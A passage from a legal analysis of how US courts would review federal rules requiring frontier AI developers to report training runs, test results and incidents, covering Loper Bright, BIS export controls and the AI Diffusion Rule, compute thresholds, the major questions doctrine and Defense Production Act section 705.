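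The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The immigration statute makes the agency's findings of fact conclusive unless any reasonable judge would have to conclude otherwise, and the Court held that this standard also applies to whether the facts amount to persecution. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) quotes a footnote in which the Court wrote that *Loper Bright* does not apply where a statute "mandates deferential review". The footnote leaves open how courts should review mixed questions of law and fact under statutes without such a provision.

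The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) criticises the result and points to an inconsistency. Two months later, the same administrative board reversed an immigration judge who had protected a transgender woman from Jamaica. The board reviewed from scratch whether the mistreatment she faced would be torture, because it treated that as a legal question. So when an applicant wins, the government gets fresh review inside the agency, while an applicant who loses gets deferential review in court. The criticism is fair as policy, but it doesn't show that the Court misread the statute, which governs only review by courts.

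Congress can also make review stricter. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires substantial evidence for certain rules. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit treated that standard as more demanding than ordinary review when it struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban.

Health agencies have had more mixed results than immigration authorities. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, which Gluck co-wrote, reports that courts cited *Loper Bright* sparingly in health cases during that year, and that most courts that cited it mentioned it only in passing or found that it changed nothing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost its rule on laboratory-developed tests, but the Sixth Circuit upheld a rule on abortion counselling at clinics with federal grants, partly because it found the government's reading the best one. The Trump administration also stopped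 defending some of its predecessor's health rules, so courts never had to decide those cases.

One health case is close to Justice Kagan's example of the judge and the protein. In September 2025 a federal judge in Indiana considered whether a product was "analogous" to a protein. The judge treated the meaning of "analogous" as a legal question for the court, but whether the product was similar to a protein in the relevant respects as a question of scientific fact for the FDA. This partly addresses Kagan's worry because it leaves the chemistry to the scientists. But the judge still has to decide which respects are relevant, and in a technical field that may be most of the dispute.

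### Export controls and the missing APA

US law has come closest to regulating frontier models directly through export controls, where agencies have unusual protection from judicial review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act exempts functions exercised under it from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, including section 706. A company therefore can't bring an ordinary APA suit claiming that BIS misread the Act or acted arbitrarily.

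A challenger can still claim that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its powers. In *Federal Express Corp. v. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx objected that BIS could hold it liable for helping with an illegal export even if it did not know the export was illegal. The appeals court in Washington asked whether BIS had clearly departed from its mandate, not whether BIS had the best reading of the Act, and FedEx lost. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared *ultra vires* claims in general to a "Hail Mary pass", a last throw in American football that rarely works.

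*Loper Bright* rested on section 706, so it does not directly change this standard. A developer could reply, as Judge Rao reasoned about the labour statute, that judges interpret laws independently whether or not the APA tells them to. That reply is weaker here because Congress left out the APA's wording and also closed off the usual suit. BIS may therefore have more room under the Act than an ordinary agency had under *Chevron*, when courts at least asked whether the agency's reading was reasonable. Despite the exemption, a criminal defendant could still dispute what the Act prohibits.

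*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) examines the Entity List, which names more than 600 foreign companies, institutions and people that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Five departments sit on the committee that decides whom to list. The committee can add a party by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously. To list a party, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party is, or might become, involved in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy.

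Moloney expects courts to keep upholding broad national-security judgments by BIS, because Congress delegated them and they depend on factual expertise. She is probably right about individual listings. She relies partly on *Gray*, which fits a decision that one company is likely to pass chips to a foreign army, but fits a general rule for all AI developers much less well. For a general rule, the limits on judicial review probably protect BIS more than its expertise does.

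*Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how far the protection extends. BIS had listed a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labour. The Act's provision on the list refers to five kinds of threat, including weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not to human rights abuses. The appeals court still refused to suspend the listing, relying, as Moloney notes, on the Secretary of Commerce's further power to take actions necessary to carry out the Act. The labour board's general powers were not enough to support its rule in the hospital case, but the judges there were looking for the best reading of the statute.

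### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 under the Export Control Reform Act. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule let 18 allied countries buy advanced chips with almost no restrictions, capped sales to most others, and kept the existing bans for countries such as China and Russia. It also imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it. These controls covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.

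AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule's extensive reporting terms, most of which applied to data-centre operators that BIS had approved to receive chips abroad without a separate licence for each shipment.

| What companies had to report | When |
|---|---|
| Chips received and in stock and, for operators approved country by country, current customers | Every six months |
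| Theft, loss or tampering during shipment | Within 30 days |
| Any failure to meet the conditions of approval | Whenever it happened |
| An accredited outside assessor's confirmation of the data centre's security | Every year, available to BIS |
| A buyer's certification for small exports of chips | Within 30 days of export |

Two of these terms resemble the fourth and fifth duties because they involve incident reports and an outside assessor. But the reports covered chips and the security of buildings and networks, and no term required a developer to test a model's capabilities or to report that a model had acted outside its limits. Most of the terms were also conditions of a benefit. An operator accepted them in return for chips, and BIS could withdraw its approval if the operator broke them.

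A developer that trained its models in the United States and kept the weights there could avoid nearly all of this. The rule did not prohibit giving foreign customers access to a model over the internet. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export, but the rule required no licence to share weights with permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the allied countries.

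The Act is therefore a good basis for requiring information about chips and weights that cross borders, but a poor one for requiring general domestic testing. BIS could point to its power over certain activities of Americans "wherever located", but Congress limited that power to stated purposes, and a duty to report every serious incident would be hard to tie to them. BIS seems to have recognised this problem, because it relied on the Defense Production Act when it proposed domestic reporting for large models in 2024.

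### What national security covers

Courts defer to the government on how dangerous a foreign actor is, how to interpret intelligence, and which restrictions are likely to work. Judges usually can't check these assessments, and much of the evidence is secret.

Courts do not defer to an agency on the meaning of a statute just because the subject is national security. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit accepted that the danger was real but held that parts of the service were software that nobody could own or alter, and so were not "property" that the emergency-powers statute let the Treasury block.

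The Treasury's action was open to ordinary APA review, so the challengers only had to show that theirs was the better reading of the statute. If they had challenged BIS instead, they would have had to show that it had clearly departed from its mandate. Separately, some judges would apply the major questions doctrine less strictly in foreign affairs.

Officials writing an AI rule would do well to follow Moloney's advice to BIS and cite the particular statutory purpose, with facts. A model that can find weaknesses in power-grid software fits the Act's concern with attacks on critical infrastructure. A model that deceives its testers might be just as worrying, but the agency would have to explain how the deception threatens one of the interests Congress named.

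### A threshold of 10^26 operations

Suppose an agency other than BIS, subject to ordinary APA review, requires a report from every developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

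A court decides without deference whether the agency may regulate based on the computation used to train a model, because that is a question of law. If Congress gave the agency power to require reports from whichever companies it considers appropriate, the agency can probably use computation to choose them, much as other regulators use a company's size or a plant's output. If the statute covers only products that pose an "unreasonable risk", a computation threshold can't replace a finding of risk, and the agency would have to show that training above the threshold is a sound basis for that finding.

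If the agency passes that test, its choice of 10^26 over some other number is a technical judgment, which courts review under *State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas*. The agency doesn't have to prove that 10^26 is better than a slightly lower figure. Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and courts accept that if the agency explains why it chose a number in that range.

A good record would start with test results for models of different sizes, showing that dangerous abilities become more common near the threshold. It would estimate how many developers the rule covers and what reporting costs them. It would consider the obvious alternatives, including tests of capability and the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. It would also settle how to count operations, for example whether later fine-tuning adds to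 the total. The agency could mention that President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used 10^26, but that order has been repealed, and its use of the number is not evidence of danger.

Even a well-supported computation threshold will become outdated. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer can match a model that once took 10^26 operations with only 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/*h*). If *h* is 12, that falls to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, an eighth of the threshold, and the rule misses models as capable as those that prompted it. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more developers exceed the threshold and the rule covers models that are no longer remarkable.

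The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with part of this problem. Its control on weights exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. As published models improved, the effective threshold could rise above 10^26 operations, but it could never fall below that. The exemption made sense for export controls, because there is little point in restricting a model that is no better than one anybody can download. But a model can cause a serious incident even if a published one is just as capable, so an agency that wants incident reports would need its own reasons for copying the exemption.

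An outdated threshold does not automatically become invalid, because courts review a rule on the record the agency had when it adopted the rule. A developer or a safety group would normally petition the agency to change the threshold and, if it refused, challenge the refusal. Courts review such refusals very deferentially, but the Supreme Court overturned one in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), after EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars for reasons unconnected to the statute. If petitioners could show that models trained with 10^25 operations now pass the same tests that justified 10^26, the agency would have trouble defending a refusal that only repeated its original reasons. The agency could reduce that risk by promising in the rule to review the threshold every year, and then doing so.

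## Testing whether the claimed power is too large

An agency can have a plausible reading of its statute and good technical reasons for its rule, and still lose because a court doubts that Congress would grant so much power in such general words. Lawyers call this reasoning the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court had used it for decades, but no majority opinion used the name until 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

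### Coal plants and student loans

The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act required EPA to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had always taken that to mean equipment or methods that make an individual plant run more cleanly. In the 2015 rule, it decided that the best system for coal plants included moving electricity generation to gas, wind and solar. No existing coal plant could meet the new limits by improving its own equipment, so owners would have to cut output, pay for cleaner generation or buy credits. EPA projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

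The Court ruled 6–3 that EPA lacked this power. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a shift away from coal could fit the dictionary definition of a "system". But in an extraordinary case, he wrote, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" rather than just a plausible reading of the statute. He considered this case extraordinary because EPA had discovered a transformative new power in an old and minor provision that it had used only a handful of times. EPA had also admitted, in a request for special funding, that projecting trends across the electricity system took expertise it hadn't traditionally needed, and Congress had repeatedly rejected similar schemes.

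Justice Gorsuch, in a concurrence, sorted the precedents into two lists. One covers what makes a question major: great political significance, control over a significant part of the economy (or billions of dollars in private spending), and intrusion into an area that states normally govern. The other covers what a court should look at when it asks whether Congress clearly granted the power:

- how directly the words address the matter, and how prominent they are in the statute
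- whether the statute's age and focus fit the problem
- how the agency has read the statute in the past
- whether the action matches the agency's mission and expertise

A year later, the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) applied the doctrine to student debt. A 2003 law let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of federal loan programmes during a national emergency, and the Secretary tried to use it to cancel about $430 billion in loans. Six Justices held that he couldn't. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the majority called the question major partly because the Secretary's reading would have given him control over a significant part of the economy, and partly because the public was fiercely divided over cancellation. But the majority also said that the plan failed under ordinary interpretation. Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions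 doctrine* quotes the majority's explanation that it was following a "familiar practice of providing multiple grounds". The case is therefore weak evidence of how much the doctrine adds to ordinary interpretation.

### The tariff case

The most recent test was the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

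The Court held 6–3 that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. The six Justices in the majority agreed on an argument from the text. Congress listed nine things a President may do under the Act, and taxing is not one of them. The government could name no other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. Its reading would also have let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

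Only three of the six, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts stressed that no President had used the Act for tariffs in nearly half a century. He also cited the government's own estimates that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion, far more than the sums in earlier cases. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the tariffs failed the normal test. Justice Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito. He called himself a strong proponent of the doctrine but thought this Act was clear enough, partly because an appeals court had accepted the same words in an earlier law as authority for President Nixon's import surcharge.

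The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps. The major questions doctrine still has six votes in an ordinary case involving an agency and an American company, because the three dissenters accept it for domestic regulation.

The government wanted an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts replied that the same argument had failed in *Nebraska*, and quoted Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The government and Kavanaugh also wanted an exception for foreign affairs, where Congress often gives Presidents wide discretion on purpose. Roberts answered more narrowly that the Constitution assigns peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, so he saw no reason to presume that Congress had given them away, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

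A six-Justice majority rejected the emergency exception in *Nebraska*, so it is unavailable for now. No majority has accepted or rejected the foreign affairs exception. Three Justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, three refused to make that exception for tariffs, and three did not need to decide. An agency that controls the export of model weights could fairly invoke the exception. An agency that requires American developers to test models domestically would find it much harder to do so, and Kavanaugh himself pointed out that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America.

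### A rule or a way of reading

The Justices who apply the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a substantive rule that protects Congress's power to make laws. In his view, officials who claim an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it, because otherwise a resourceful executive will keep finding new powers in old statutes.

Barrett thinks the doctrine is just ordinary reading in context. In *Nebraska* she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. A babysitter who takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel has followed the literal words but misunderstood the instruction. If the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter, the trip would be fine. Similarly, she argues, a reader who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress expects Congress to make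 the biggest policy decisions itself, unless there are signs that it delegated them.

The difference matters in a close case. Suppose a judge narrowly concludes that the word "reports" in an old statute is best read to include reports of AI incidents. On Barrett's account, the judge has already considered the size of the power, so the agency wins, but on Gorsuch's, the judge can still demand clearer statutory language. Barrett objects that this would impose a "clarity tax" on Congress, and asks why judges should get in the way if the Constitution permits Congress to grant the power.

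Barrett's version fits better with *Loper Bright*, under which only the best reading of a statute is permissible. It would be odd for courts to then reject that reading as insufficiently clear. But Gorsuch has some support in the text of *West Virginia*, where Roberts wrote that the doctrine is distinct from routine interpretation and can defeat readings that courts would otherwise uphold. Kagan agrees with that description of the earlier cases, and she dissented in them because she thinks the Court used the doctrine to override what Congress had written.

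Kagan's method also includes "a modicum of common sense" about how Congress delegates, and she asks whether Congress has ever granted, or would be likely to grant, the claimed power. Gorsuch suggested that this made her a convert to the major questions doctrine, which she denied. An agency that claims a surprising power to regulate AI should still expect every Justice to ask a similar question.

### How much power Congress may give away

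A constitutional limit called nondelegation underlies the doctrine. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so Congress can't simply hand that power to someone else. Since 1928 the Court has asked whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is easy to pass, and the Court has used nondelegation to strike down federal statutes in only two cases, both in 1935.

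In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept that test and voted 6–3 to uphold the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had not capped the fees, but it had said what the money was for and that the funding should be "sufficient". The majority read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

Congress could therefore give an agency broad power over frontier AI if it stated a purpose and some boundaries. A law that allowed an agency to require "reports needed to assess risks to critical infrastructure" should easily satisfy the nondelegation limit. The limit affects old statutes mostly through how courts interpret them. If an agency reads a vague clause as allowing any measure it likes, a court has reason to prefer a narrower reading that avoids the constitutional problem.

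Gorsuch reads Thomas's dissent in the tariff case as instead applying the nondelegation doctrine only where Congress hands over power to set the conditions for taking someone's life, liberty or property. Under that view, a developer facing fines for late incident reports could still raise a nondelegation objection, because a fine takes property.

### Mobilising industry under a security law

Some defence officials worry about the uncertainty over security statutes. In *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, Ward (2025) imagines a crisis with China in early 2027. The President uses the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make the largest weapons manufacturers build new systems before they finish older ones or fill foreign orders. The companies sue, citing the major questions doctrine, and mobilisation is delayed until the courts rule. Ward, who heads an industrial-base division at the Pentagon,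 argues that years of litigation would defeat the purpose of mobilising even if the companies lost.

The Act lets the President allocate materials and services as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", the kind of broad language the Court has found unclear in major questions cases. There is also very little case law on the Act, because the government has rarely used it on a disruptive scale since the Korean War. Ward doubts that a court would easily treat a multibillion-dollar order to an American company as a matter of foreign relations or national security.

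Ward also tries to estimate how much money must be at stake to trigger the doctrine. The Court invoked it over a pandemic ban on evictions with nearly $50 billion at stake, and it described loan cancellation, estimated at $469 billion to $519 billion, as "staggering". Ward infers that $50 billion might be enough, though he warns that this is a big oversimplification. The figure is probably also too high, because when Roberts listed the stakes of earlier cases in the tariff decision, he included *West Virginia* for "billions of dollars in compliance costs".

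The tariff decision, which came after Ward wrote, makes his concern about emergencies look more serious. But he was writing about orders that rearrange production across an industry, and an AI reporting rule under the same Act would require far less. His remedy, which would suit both, is for the Pentagon to tell Congress specifically what it expects to do under the Act, and for Congress to rewrite any language too vague to support those actions.

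### The argument that AI oversight is a major question

A developer challenging a rule that imposes the five duties would work through the factors in *West Virginia*. The agency has a reply to each, though some are stronger than others.

The developer would first argue that the economic stakes are large, because businesses across the economy use frontier models and a delayed release can be very expensive. The agency would answer that the court should look at what the rule costs, not how much the industry is worth. If 15 developers each assigned ten people to incident reporting, at $400,000 a person, the total would be $60 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the sum in the eviction case.

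Courts consider what else the agency's reading would allow, as well as the cost of the first rule. Roberts observed that EPA's theory might let it force coal plants to stop making power altogether. A developer would argue that if an agency can order reports because it thinks them necessary, it could ban a model for the same reason. The agency needs to read the statute as granting a power with an obvious limit, such as a power to require "reports," because a power to do whatever is "necessary" may have none.

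The second premise is that the subject is politically controversial. Americans disagree about whether the government should slow AI development or license it. The agency can reply that the precedents concerned disputes over the specific measure an agency had adopted, such as a vaccine mandate or loan cancellation. The dispute over incident reports is narrower, and six leading companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors in the September Accord.

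Officials can easily weaken that reply by playing up a rule's importance. In *West Virginia*, Gorsuch quoted the White House's promise of an "aggressive transformation" of the energy industry as a sign that the rule was important. He also suggested that a President's personal involvement can count as evidence that a question is major. A developer would therefore quote the Super Intelligence Force's description of disclosure as a national security duty. An agency would be wise to describe its reporting rule in more modest terms.

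Third, the developer would say that the power is new. If an agency has had a statute for 50 years and never used it on software, that looks like the "unheralded" power the Court distrusts. The Court treats disuse as evidence against a power because officials who had it would presumably have used it. Presidents, for example, had reasons to impose tariffs throughout the life of the emergency-powers Act and always relied on other laws. But no agency could have demanded reports about frontier models before they existed, so disuse in those years doesn't suggest that the agency lacks the power.

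It also matters whether the agency is claiming a new power or applying an existing one to a new subject. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court upheld a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for staff at federally funded healthcare facilities. The government had not traditionally required vaccines at these facilities, but it had regularly imposed other health and safety conditions on them. An agency that already collects accident reports from several industries under one clause is in a similar position when it adds AI developers. If an agency has only used the clause to request documents, an order to run new tests will look much more novel.

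The fourth premise, a mismatch with the agency's field, depends on which agency acts. The Court did not let the CDC regulate evictions or OSHA order vaccination against the general hazards of a pandemic. The Commerce Department can point to NIST's technical work on AI, while the FTC would do better to confine itself to deception and unfair treatment of consumers. Hiring engineers would help an agency write a better rule but probably wouldn't cure a mismatch, since the doctrine concerns the mission Congress assigned. A request to Congress for money to build AI expertise from nothing might be used against the agency, as a similar request by EPA was.

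Finally, a developer would argue that the rule is an attempt to get around Congress, which has considered bills on federal AI oversight and incident reporting without enacting them. The agency has a fairly strong reply while the bills are pending, because Congress has not rejected them. In *West Virginia* the Court relied on repeated refusals over several years. Even Justice Gorsuch uses failed bills only to decide whether a question is major, not what an earlier statute means. The developer's argument would become much stronger if Congress voted down a reporting duty and an agency then imposed the same one.

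These premises make a good case against a federal licence for frontier models. Licensing would let officials decide whether companies could sell their main product, and a court would want Congress to have explicitly authorised that. The premises make a much weaker case against a duty to report incidents to the government, because the developer would still decide what to build and when to release it.

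A larger power does not automatically include a smaller one. In the tariff case, the government argued that a President who can block imports completely must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that taxing differs from blocking "in kind, not degree". Likewise, an agency that can take dangerous products off the market can't assume that it may also demand reports about them. A reporting duty's modest size helps the agency avoid the major questions doctrine, but the agency must still show that the statute authorizes the duty.

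### Where the line probably falls

| Duty | Is it likely to be a major question? | What would make it one |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Very unlikely | The developer must wait for permission to start |
| Results of tests already run | Unlikely | Officials may hold back a release while they review the results |
| Prescribed tests | Uncertain | The model must pass before release |
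| Incident reports within 72 hours | Unlikely | A report automatically suspends the model |
| Outside evaluator at the developer's expense | Uncertain | The evaluator must approve the release |

An agency's claimed power probably becomes too large when it goes beyond learning about models to controlling whether companies may build or release them. Requirements to run prescribed tests or use outside evaluators are close to that line because they can easily turn into controls. A test that only informs the government takes staff time and computing power, but if officials can keep adding tests until they are satisfied, the developer in effect needs their permission. For the outside evaluator requirement, the more immediate problem is likely to be whether the statute, read in the ordinary way, authorizes it at all.

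If an agency combined all five duties in one rule under one general clause, each duty would be harder to defend. A judge might see the combined rule as a new system for supervising a whole industry, whereas a separate reporting rule would have looked routine. The agency could reduce this risk by adopting the duties separately, or by tying each to its own statutory provision and stating that the rest should remain in force if a court strikes one down.

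If a court did call one of the duties a major question, the agency could still win by showing clear authorization. Kavanaugh insists that Congress doesn't have to use "magic words", and Barrett accepts less obvious clues than an explicit grant, so neither would necessarily require a statute that mentions AI. But in the tariff case, Roberts gave weight to how Congress usually writes, and found that it uses words such as "duty" when it delegates the power to impose tariffs. A developer could make the same argument by pointing to the nuclear defect law, in which Congress expressly required reporting. The agency would then want a statute that at least names "reports" and plainly covers the companies that must file them.

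## Worked example: the Defense Production Act and the 2024 proposal for AI reporting

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act expressly lets the President require "reports" from "any person", which includes every AI company. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on it to propose that companies training the largest AI models notify the government every quarter. BIS never finalized the rule, so no court has reviewed it. An administration that wants to compel AI reports will probably still look to section 705 first.

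### What section 705 allows

Congress passed *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) during the Korean War so that the government could turn civilian industry to military needs. Title I lets the President make companies fill defense orders ahead of other orders, and Title III lets the President expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the President collect the information needed to use those powers.

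Under the Defense Production Act, the President may "obtain such information from, require such reports and the keeping of such records by" any person, including a corporation. He may also inspect a company's records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. He can act by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". A 2012 executive order delegates this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it.

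The demand has to be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the Act. This delegates discretion more plainly than the "necessary and appropriate" clause in the herring case, because Congress used the word "discretion" itself. But the discretion covers only what to ask for in order to administer this Act, and a court would decide for itself whether a demand has anything to do with the Act.

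Congress made that connection easier to show in two ways. It added authority for the President to collect information for studies of the "capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". It also defined "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as weapons. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems so vital that their failure would debilitate national security.

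Congress also attached two conditions, which are not onerous but matter for AI. Before officials use the power, a "competent authority" must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The government must also make sure that no "adequate and authoritative data" are available from a federal or other responsible agency.

Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish its information unless the President finds that secrecy would harm the national defense.

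### Whether the power is in force

The Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but let it lapse in October and November 2025. Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

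In early December 2026 the Act is in force, but only until December 11. A stopgap funding law signed in September runs until that day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the part of that law that extends expiring statutes, moves the Act's expiry to the same date. Later events suggest that the final law kept these extensions. A cybersecurity law extended in the same draft now runs until December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026), and the administration announced in October that it would use the Defense Production Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

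Congress renewed the Act last December through the annual defense authorization law and could do so again this year, though this year's authorization bill was still unresolved in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. A separate House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031. It would also raise the maximum fine under section 705 to $100,000, stop the President from using that section to obtain sensitive personal information, and create a subcommittee to study how AI and other technologies affect national defense. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of August it had no Senate counterpart. If Congress passed the bill as written, BIS could argue that Congress had reconsidered section 705 after the 2024 controversy and left most of the power intact. That would be modest evidence, since Congress might not have been thinking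 about AI reports.

A lapse might not end the power immediately. Section 705 applies while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which, read literally, would keep it in force until December 2028. But *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) does not include section 705 in its list of provisions exempt from expiry. A developer could therefore argue that the two-year phrase expired along with the other non-exempt provisions. BIS would answer that this reading makes the phrase pointless, and judges try to avoid such readings.

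The Act is probably best read as giving the government two years to finish work already under way, such as checking whether companies obeyed earlier orders. A new AI reporting rule would be hard to defend in that period because very little of the Act would be left to administer. A developer that wilfully ignored a lawful demand before the lapse could still be prosecuted, since the Act preserves prosecutions for earlier offences.

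### What BIS proposed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for large, general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent selected companies a one-off survey in January 2024. In September it proposed to make the reporting permanent.

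The proposal covered two activities. The first was training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The second was building or acquiring a computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

The two thresholds fit together reasonably well. A cluster at the cluster threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of that capacity, and at 40 percent the same training would take about 29 days. BIS would have learned about any facility able to train a covered model within about a month, even if the owner had not yet said what it would train there.

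Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains the procedure. Every quarter, a company would tell BIS about any covered activity it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have seven days to reply.

The proposal would have required BIS to ask companies about the results of any safety red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. BIS would also have had to ask how companies protected their model weights from theft. The proposal stated that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so BIS could have asked about others.

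The proposal therefore contained the first of the five duties and most of the second. It did not require developers to run particular tests, report incidents by a deadline or hire an evaluator. BIS could perhaps have asked about past incidents through its open-ended questions, but only after sending a questionnaire.

Leading developers mostly asked for adjustments to the proposal. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to respond, changes to some definitions and better protection for sensitive information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. Bullock concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely, because the challenger would probably have to be a regulated company and none had objected to mandatory reporting itself.

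He also expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. BIS never issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but Congress had granted the power to collect them, so that power remained. The January orders also changed policy without offering a legal opinion that section 705 could not support AI reporting, so they would do only limited damage to a later agency's case for reading the section more broadly.

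The President could therefore have BIS require incident reports under section 705, an option his Super Intelligence Force did not use in October 2026. If BIS had demanded the reports by regulation and for a defined purpose, developers would have had a legal requirement to comply with or challenge.

### The case for the rule

The government has used section 705 for decades to survey industries that supply the military. BIS assessed the artificial intelligence industry once before, in 1994. The government still surveys manufacturers. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 organisations on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. A court looking for long practice would find plenty of it, at least for questions about what an industry can produce.

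The 2024 proposal went further than earlier surveys, which normally produced one assessment of one industry, because it had no end date. Bullock argues that nothing in the Act forbids continuous surveys. The Act's statement of policy supports him, because Congress wrote there that defense procurement agencies "should continuously assess" whether domestic industry can meet the country's needs, in peacetime as well as in emergencies. A policy statement doesn't create a power to demand reports, but it can help a court decide how far an existing power extends. Repeated surveys also suit an industry whose products change every few months.

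Section 705 doesn't require an emergency, contrary to another common objection to the rule. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) opposed the rule as a misuse of emergency powers when AI was not an emergency. Congress referred to emergencies in other parts of the Act, such as a clause that relaxes the conditions for loan guarantees during one. H.R. 7688 would add an emergency or disaster requirement to the priority powers in Title I, which would be unnecessary if the whole Act already had one.

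President George H. W. Bush's 1992 objection to section 705 also helps the government. After signing a renewal of the Act, he complained that using the section to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". He was objecting to how officials might use the power, which makes most sense if the text allowed that use. James Baker, a former federal judge whom Bullock quotes, wrote in 2021 that section 705 was "clearly written", although he expected companies to fight its use on AI.

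### The case against it

The foundation's better objection was that the rule would extend federal oversight into areas where the government lacked clear authority. Section 705 supports the administration of a law about industrial supply, and on this view BIS was using it for a different purpose, to supervise product safety.

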